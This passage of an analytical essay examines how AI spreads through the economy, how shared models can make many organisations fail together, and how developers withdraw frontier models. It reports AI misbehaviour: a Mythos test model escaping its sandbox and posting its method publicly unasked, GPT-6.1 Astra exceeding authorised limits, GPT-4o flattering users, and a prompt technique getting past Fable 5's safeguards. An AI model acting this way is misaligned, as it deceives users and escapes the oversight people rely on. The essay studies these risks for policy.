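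The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations. The drop is much steeper for individual job tasks. In more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but the share reaches half in less than 3% of tasks.

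The longest series on firms' AI use comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", and by Allen's figures the share saying yes rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording.

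On the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that it had then reached 22%. The share grew steadily, by four percentage points in eight months, which was a little slower than firms had expected. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

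### More code, few more products

AI has spread furthest in the software industry, so that is a good place to look for its effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier and compared their output. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, to agents that work alone on a whole assignment.

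| What the developer produced | With all AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in coding activity, measured in commits, became a 30% rise in finished releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a weak-link model, in which AI's output is of little use until people have reviewed it, combined it and decided to release it. A simple version of the model is

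*Y* = (½·*A*^−3 + ½·*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is output, *A* is the work that AI speeds up, and *H* is the human effort that has to follow. Both *A* and *H* start at 1, and the equal weights are only for illustration. The exponent −3 corresponds to the researchers' estimate of how poorly one input substitutes for the other (an elasticity of 0.25). If *A* rises to 2.8 and people do no more than before, output rises by 24%. If *A* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Faster coding soon stops helping unless AI also takes over some of the reviewing and releasing.

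The researchers also looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not risen, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them.

This study leaves out software that firms build for themselves, which would not appear in any app store. Some of the missing benefit could be there. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some piece of software because it could build it with AI coding tools.

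McKinsey's survey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June 2026, shows a similar gap between activity and results. Among respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Of all respondents, 80% said AI made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. McKinsey calls that share flat, compared with 39% in the previous year's survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). The lack of growth is more notable because nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI, which puts those organisations well ahead of the average business in adopting it.

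@IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports on a survey of about 6,000 executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used some form of AI, and 89% had seen no effect on productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Most of their answers covered a period that ended before the agents of 2026 were available, so the result could soon be out of date. For now, the economic evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, because many firms have AI but few have rebuilt their work around it.

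### The youngest workers

The most discussed exception concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

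The 19% gap combines two changes. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. That left it 19% lower in the exposed occupations relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so roughly half the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. In the exposed occupations, firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, possibly because AI is better at textbook knowledge than at what people learn from experience.

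Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. Higher interest rates are one alternative, because rates rose sharply in 2022 and higher rates also discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist them. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

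The study is a reasonable warning sign but weak proof. It also shows how hard it is to learn from gradual spread. After three and a half years, with monthly records on millions of people, economists still can't agree on whether AI has made it harder for graduates to find work. The bus company, by contrast, knows within days that its update caused the crashes. Slow spread gives people more time to look, but time alone doesn't reveal the cause when a technology changes hiring a little at thousands of firms while interest rates and much else are changing too.

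### Adoption without permission

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption rather than the most cautious institutions. A hospital that buys a tool to predict sepsis holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can just ask ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a third survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

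Allen shows that most of the gap between 41% of workers and 18% of firms probably comes from how surveys count firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore gives a much lower figure than one that counts workers. When another survey weighted firms by number of employees, 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI. Allen doubts that unauthorised use, where people use AI without telling their employers, still explains much of the difference between surveys, though it may remain a problem for the organisations concerned.

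Small businesses provide better evidence of informal adoption. In a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, described in MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19% of workers said that employees exploring on their own had mostly driven adoption at their workplace, and 11% said the organisation had. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for business owners, who are probably keener on AI than most owners. Of those using AI, 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it, and only 18% had fully integrated it into core operations.

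Both sides are therefore partly right. Individuals have taken up AI quickly, often before their employers made rules for it. Their informal use has changed organisations much less, and in the Chamber's survey only 6% of the small-business workers who use AI said they used it to automate work with little human involvement. Some measures of adoption have also fallen, although the AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that its own comparable figures were the lowest they would ever be. Mint cites a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work dropped from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September.

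The AI Futures Project has a better argument against counting hours of AI use. A few minutes of use can matter a great deal if the decision is important enough, and surveys of work hours would hardly register it. For example, an official could take a tariff policy from a chatbot in one short session. The group notes press reports that something like this may have happened in the White House in 2025, though the government denies it.

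Informal use also weakens the main benefit of gradual spread. Hospitals knew they had bought Epic's sepsis tool, so when it failed, somebody could count the cases it missed. If a doctor privately asks a chatbot about a treatment and the answer is wrong, the hospital may never learn that AI was involved. New versions can also spread without a separate decision to adopt each one. A factory owner had to choose to buy a better motor, but an AI developer can give its existing users a new model overnight. A fault in that model may therefore reach millions of people in a day, even if AI as a whole takes decades to spread.

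### Attackers don't need to reorganise a firm

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip "the slow process of organizational adoption", so they do not claim that slow diffusion protects against deliberate misuse. They think the outcome depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

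Most of the limits in their own account are much weaker for an attacker. A criminal doesn't need a polished product, a training programme or a change in the law. Unreliability is also less of an obstacle. No business would let an AI tool deal with its customers if the tool succeeded only 2% of the time. But an attacker who loses almost nothing by failing can try 200 times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 98% (1 − 0.98^200).

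Some misuse still requires steps that AI can't skip. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put obstacles at these steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial struggled with laboratory work, which shows that practical skill can still be a barrier. Computer crime requires fewer physical steps.

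Defenders are mostly organisations. A hospital that wants to use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems has to choose a product, pay for it, train its staff and change how they work, all of which takes time. The same delays that make job losses gradual can leave the hospital exposed to an attacker who started using the same model on the day it came out.

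## Breadth of use and shared failure

The fifth assumption of the ordinary product cycle is that failures stay local, as a wrong time in the bus app does. Two features of frontier AI, which people often confuse, could make this assumption false. Breadth means that one model serves unrelated uses. Systemic reach means that many organisations fail, or are attacked, at the same time.

Breadth of use and shared failure can occur separately. Spreadsheet programs have about as many uses as any software, but a wrong formula in a school's budget does no harm to a bank. Epic's sepsis tool had only one use, yet every hospital that bought it got the same gaps in detection.

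### One model, many regulators

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications that together affect billions of people in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Each field has regulators who know it well, but a medical or banking regulator sees only how a model is used in its own field.

Suppose a new version of a model starts inventing details when it summarises long documents. A hospital finds that a patient's notes list an allergy the patient doesn't have, and a bank finds that a loan file lists an income nobody declared. If they report these mistakes at all, the hospital tells a medical regulator and the bank tells a financial one, so each regulator has one odd case. The developer is in the best position to connect the two cases, but it may not know what its customers did with the summaries.

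Breadth by itself therefore mostly delays the discovery of a fault. It is a weak argument against regulating by sector, since a medical regulator understands the danger of an invented allergy better than an AI specialist. But somebody has to compare cases across sectors, and comparison is difficult even within one sector. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes a survey by the board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Most authorities that responded collected data on AI adoption, but they defined AI in different ways, and only a few collected anything on whether AI was making firms act alike in markets.

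### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose that *n* organisations each have a probability *p* of failing in a given month. The expected number of failures is *np*, whether or not the failures are related. Any relation between them affects the variance, which measures how widely the number of failures varies around its average.

Each organisation contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. If two organisations tend to fail together, the pair contributes something more. The correlation ρ measures this tendency, and equals 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Counting each pair in both orders, there are *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, and each contributes ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Adding everything up gives

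variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of failure in a given month, the average is 10 failures a month. The standard deviation depends heavily on ρ.

| Correlation between failures (ρ) | Average failures a month | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 0.3 | 10 | about 55 |
| 1 | 10 | about 100 |

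The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 55 around an average of 10 means many months with few failures and an occasional month with far more. For example, if no organisation fails in 30 months out of 31 and 310 fail in the remaining one, the average is still 10 a month and ρ is about 0.3. If ten hospitals lose their computers, other hospitals can take their patients and the supplier can send engineers to each of them, but if 310 lose them at once, there may not be enough spare beds or engineers.

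Adding more organisations doesn't solve the problem. Independent failures average out over a larger group, which is how insurance works. But when failures are correlated with ρ at 0.3, the share of organisations that fail has a standard deviation of about 5.4 percentage points however large the group is.

A shared model can still make each organisation safer. Suppose that 1,000 organisations replace their own tools, which fail independently in 2% of months, with a shared model that fails in 1%. The average falls from 20 failures a month to 10, but the standard deviation rises from about 4 to about 55 if ρ, the correlation between any two organisations' failures, is 0.3. Each organisation has good reason to switch because its own risk halves, and none can estimate ρ from its own records.

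Economists know this problem from banking. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, describes three ways that sensible decisions can make a whole system fragile. Trouble can spread between firms through their financial links, one shock can hit many firms exposed to the same risk, or debts and crowded bets can build up slowly and then unwind quickly. Reliance on one AI model is mainly a shared exposure of the second kind, though AI traders that all favour the same shares could also cause a slow build-up of crowded bets.

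### Different models, similar mistakes

Organisations that use the same model tend to share its errors. Choosing models from different companies avoids this only if those models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the multiple-choice answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87%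 of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

These percentages are not values of ρ, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a closer measure of ρ. It studied models that grade other models' work and found an average correlation of 0.24 between different models' errors. If organisations' failures had that correlation, the standard deviation in the example above would be about 49. Retraining the same base model from a different random starting point did little to vary its mistakes, since the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

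Forecasting produced much higher figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong, but human forecasters' errors usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o was already old by 2026, and newer models' errors may be more or less correlated.

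N-version programming is an old method in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's output. It depends on the versions failing differently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with twelve models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. Programs that passed basic tests solved a problem completely 88% of the time on average, and majority votes among five of them raised this to 91%. That is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, which implies that independence would have raised the figure to about 95%. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The programs also failed together more on unusual inputs, such as the largest number a problem allowed,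 where a backup would be most useful.

People make shared mistakes too. Nogueira and colleagues describe a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written independently by human programmers often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read an ambiguous instruction in the same way. When an organisation replaces its staff's judgement with a model, the correlation between errors may therefore rise from a low level, rather than from zero, as in the forecasting study. The increase may not be the same in every kind of work.

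The studies disagree about whether better models will make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways, at least compared with other companies' models. The two studies used different tasks and measures. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined combinations of 30 models and found that several common measures of how much models differ are confounded by the models' capability, so both trends are uncertain. All of these studies still found that models share more errors than they would if they failed independently.

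It is harder to show that shared errors harm people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 firms ranking at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. But random ranking is a poor baseline, since competent human recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm for every decision raises the risk of people being shut out everywhere. They also warn against reasoning by analogy with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest.

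### What financial regulators found

Shared errors can make organisations fail together only if those organisations depend on the models for something important. Finance is a good place to check because its regulators have looked for this kind of risk since 2008.

The Financial Stability Board divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. It found that chips are the most concentrated layer and that a few companies also control cloud computing. Some companies now operate in several layers. Two chatbots that a bank buys from different developers may therefore run in the same company's data centres. But outside suppliers can make a bank more secure than it would be by itself, and open-weight models reduce dependence because a bank can keep a copy on its own machines. In October 2025, the board thought that financial firms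 were making only limited use of generative AI for critical functions.

The Bank of England reached a similar conclusion on 1 April 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), told a parliamentary committee that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. This is good evidence that shared use of AI had not yet made British finance fragile. It also fits the adoption figures, since a bank whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails can carry on without it.

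If banks come to depend on AI models, they will have less control over changes than they are used to. Companies can often delay an ordinary software update until they have tested it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a group of regulators and industry experts, record concerns raised in February that AI suppliers often change their products at short notice and that customers have limited control over the changes. One update could then change loan assessments at hundreds of firms on the same day.

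In Britain, the Treasury can bring a supplier that no bank regulator oversees under the financial regulators' supervision by designating it a "critical third party". Breeden's letter confirmed that the Treasury had designated no suppliers in the year or more since the scheme began. The chair of the parliamentary committee complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

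### One flaw, every machine that has it

Six days after Breeden's letter, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. A model with this ability can also affect organisations that don't use AI.

Millions of machines run the same operating systems, browsers and shared code libraries. If a model finds a serious flaw in one of them, every machine that runs it is exposed until its owner installs a fix. A school that has never bought an AI product is just as exposed as one that uses AI every day. In the formula, the correlation comes from the software that everyone already shares. AI makes it more likely that an attacker can find a flaw and exploit it in many places before the owners respond.

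The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives some idea of what the model can do after getting into a network. The institute built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

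By May, when the AI Security Institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the differences between these scores. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A developer can thus end up with a model that is noticeably better at cyberattacks without announcing a new one.

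Both simulated networks were easier to attack than a careful company's would be. They were small and undefended, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute gave them network access at the start. In its first evaluation, the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The July attack provides some evidence from a real network: OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, but the company detected them.

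Financial regulators became more worried after April. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, reports that frontier AI has brought a "significant increase" in the risks to financial stability from cyber attacks and operational failures. In August Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank and chairs the Financial Stability Board (2026), warned G20 finance ministers that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reports that he asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once.

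In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, whose company makes Mythos, calls the model proof "beyond doubt" that AI is now a tool of national strategic importance. The tests support the narrower claim that the best models can carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network. That is still serious, because such networks are common.

### CrowdStrike and the flaw-finding tools

Ordinary software already fails at many organisations at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Neither AI nor an attacker caused the crashes, and none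 of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did damage on that scale.

A shared failure doesn't by itself take AI outside the ordinary product cycle. After a faulty update caused its outage, CrowdStrike promised to send updates of that kind to a few customers first, as app developers already can. AI developers can do the same with a new version of a model, but it will help them less. A crash is obvious within minutes, whereas an allergy that a model invented may stay in a patient's notes for months. A trial on 1% of customers catches such an error only if somebody checks the model's work during the trial. CrowdStrike's customers could also fix the fault by deleting one bad file, but developers can't remove a model's tendency to invent details that way.

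AI may also make accidents like CrowdStrike's more common, even at firms that don't use AI. The Bank of England expects frontier AI to uncover flaws faster, so that firms will have to repair their systems more quickly and more often. Rushed repairs get less testing and are more likely to break something.

Kapoor and Narayanan raise a different objection, about attacks, in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program enormous numbers of strange inputs and checks for crashes. Another, symbolic execution, works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Anyone, including criminals, can download these tools for free, yet the tools have mostly helped defenders. Companies could run them on their own code, which they knew much better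 than outsiders did, and fix the flaws before attackers could exploit them. Governments didn't have to restrict these tools, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask why they should have to restrict language models, which build on decades of such work.

They acknowledge that the earlier change caused problems. When computer worms were new, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. They argue that defenders recovered by making software more secure, without restricting access to computers.

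The comparison works well for finding flaws but less well for exploiting them. A fuzzer can find a crash, but a skilled person then has to turn it into a break-in, steal passwords, move between machines and work out what is worth taking. The shortage of such people has limited how many organisations could suffer a serious attack at once. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, Mythos Preview did the later part of this work itself, from its first foothold to control of the whole network. Someone who controls many copies of such a model could attack many organisations in the same week, provided that they are as poorly defended as the simulated one.

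Defenders can use the models too, and the institute says they have reported big advances in finding software flaws with the help of recent ones. Because many users share the same software, one repair by its maker can protect everybody who installs it. A browser that updates itself overnight may therefore become safer as models improve, but a hospital may miss out because its equipment is old and hard to update, or because it has no staff to install the repairs. The history of fuzzers is thus a good guide to what will happen to large software companies, but a poor one for hospitals and schools. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also count hospitals and schools among the weak defenders, would probably mostly agree.

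### The European Union's definition of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act has written the argument about reach into law. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the European market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model and the people who use their products.

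Lawyers can't easily tell which models this covers, so Article 51 adds a numerical test. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each piece of text (token). A model with 100 billion weights would pass the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25). The EU's AI Office enforces extra duties on developers of models above the threshold, although a developer may argue that its model is an exception.

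The amount of computing is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model has no users or test scores. It indicates the model's likely ability but gives little indication of how many organisations depend on it. A less powerful model built into the record systems of most European hospitals could cause wider trouble than a more powerful one with few customers. The Act partly allows for this. The European Commission can also place a model that falls below the computing threshold in the same class, and one criterion is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

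Neither test checks whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats this as a separate level of systemic risk, in which several models fail together because their makers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. Under the Act, each developer assesses its own model, and all of them could do so properly yet miss an error their models share because none had reason to look for it. Finding it would require testing the models side by side. The Bank of England has begun something like this for financial markets. Breeden describes joint work with foreign authorities on simulations that would show when AI agents trading for different firms might all sell at once.

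## Releasing, restricting and withdrawing a model

The sixth assumption of the ordinary product cycle is that a maker can always withdraw a bad product. The bus company can do this by switching off its server, which stops the app from showing times on every phone. Whether a developer can withdraw a frontier model depends on who holds the weights.

### Who holds the weights

Most people use frontier models through hosted access, where the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can add a filter, return to an older version or switch the model off, and the change reaches every user at once. These steps can't undo what people have already done with the model's answers, such as breaking into a school's network.

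Restricted access is hosted access for selected users. The developer can verify their identities, ask how they plan to use the model and monitor them closely. The government can also be among the first users. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily submit their most capable models for a government review of up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access.

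Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can delete the original file but not other people's copies. Anyone with a copy can train the safeguards out of it, and nobody has to switch if the developer later publishes a safer version. Honest users benefit from being able to keep their copies, because no company or government can suddenly take the model away.

A stolen model also cannot be recalled, but the public gets no benefit from the theft and the developer may not know who has the copies. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* describes a March 2024 report for the US State Department in which the company Gladstone AI wrote that many technical staff at frontier laboratories privately thought their security could not withstand a sustained theft campaign. Anthropic has since built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed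 more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

A rival can copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights by training another model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation. Switching off the original has no effect on the copy. Amodei wants developers to report distillation attempts to a government agency.

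### GPT-2 and a flattering update

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and declined to publish the full version for fear of misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that some researchers thought this wise and others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI then published larger and larger versions, and released the full model that November. The harm it had feared did not appear, probably in part because similar models were already available.

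Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it makes sense to do it in stages and look for problems before each new step. This works only while nobody else can build an equivalent model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release was much use because the model was so easy to replicate, though she thought it might set a useful precedent. For the next seven years, the usual practice was to test a model, add safeguards and release it.

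OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 was much more like fixing a phone app. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and praised even terrible ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. By its own account, it had given users' thumbs-up ratings too much weight in training and had not tested specifically for flattery before launch.

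The recall worked because the fault was obvious, the company still had the old version, and every copy ran on computers it controlled. Customers can make withdrawal harder even when it is technically easy. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and users who had grown attached to the old model protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

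### A head start for defenders

Anthropic revived the practice of withholding a model in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and it had stronger evidence for doing so than OpenAI had in 2019. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* also describes a test in which researchers asked an early version to break out of its sandbox and send a message to Sam Bowman, an Anthropic safety researcher. The model emailed Bowman and, without being asked, also posted details of its method on public websites.

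Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Eleven were named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, and the company was about to add some 150 organisations.

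Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. The blog Tech Trenches, which is very critical of the company, dates the delay from February to June and quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outside defenders had a shorter head start of nine weeks, because Anthropic announced its partner programme on 7 April and released a public version of the model with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

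Unauthorised people can also gain access to a restricted model. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. Anthropic still held the weights, so it could cut off the group's access by closing the accounts involved. Closing accounts would not have helped if the group had taken the weights. Adding partners strengthens defence, but also gives outsiders more possible ways to get in.

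### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to it and to Mythos 5, its version for selected users. The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which cited national security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

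The government's order suspended access only for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The trigger seems to have been a report from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor and also a competitor. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive told senior officials that his researchers had used a series of prompts to get information useful for cyberattacks out of Fable 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused".

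Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that, as the company understood it, consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make a model that resists every such technique, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

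Anthropic and the government agree that someone got round a safeguard but disagree about how much it mattered. If Anthropic is right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work, the suspension took little away from attackers. The government might still reasonably have feared that a small gap would lead to a larger one, but its letter gave no details an outsider could check.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models came back the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic also said that Commerce Department researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers did think that about the old safeguards, the case for the suspension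 looks weaker, though the quotation comes from Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

The episode showed that a company can withdraw a frontier model on very short notice, even one that by its own account had reached hundreds of millions of people. The same order against an open-weight model would have left every downloaded copy working. The suspension was also indiscriminate, because programmers fixing their own code lost access to Fable 5 along with anyone using it to attack other people's code.

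### Restricted functions and shelved models

OpenAI used a narrower restriction for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest level in its own safety rules. The public version can do ordinary work but refuses advanced requests for hacking help. Only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access over time but set no date for ending the restriction. The approach depends on filters that can distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's, which is difficult when both ask the model to find flaws in a program.

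OpenAI held back its next version because of the model's own behaviour, not because of malicious customers. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Shelving a model before launch is the easiest kind of withdrawal, because no customer depends on it yet. It also need not last long. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a public price by 25 November, though a price is not evidence that OpenAI had fixed the fault.

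In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. He also disclosed a delay to training. Anthropic paused the release because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. The company has not said when the pause will end. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly" eleven days after the company's shares began trading.

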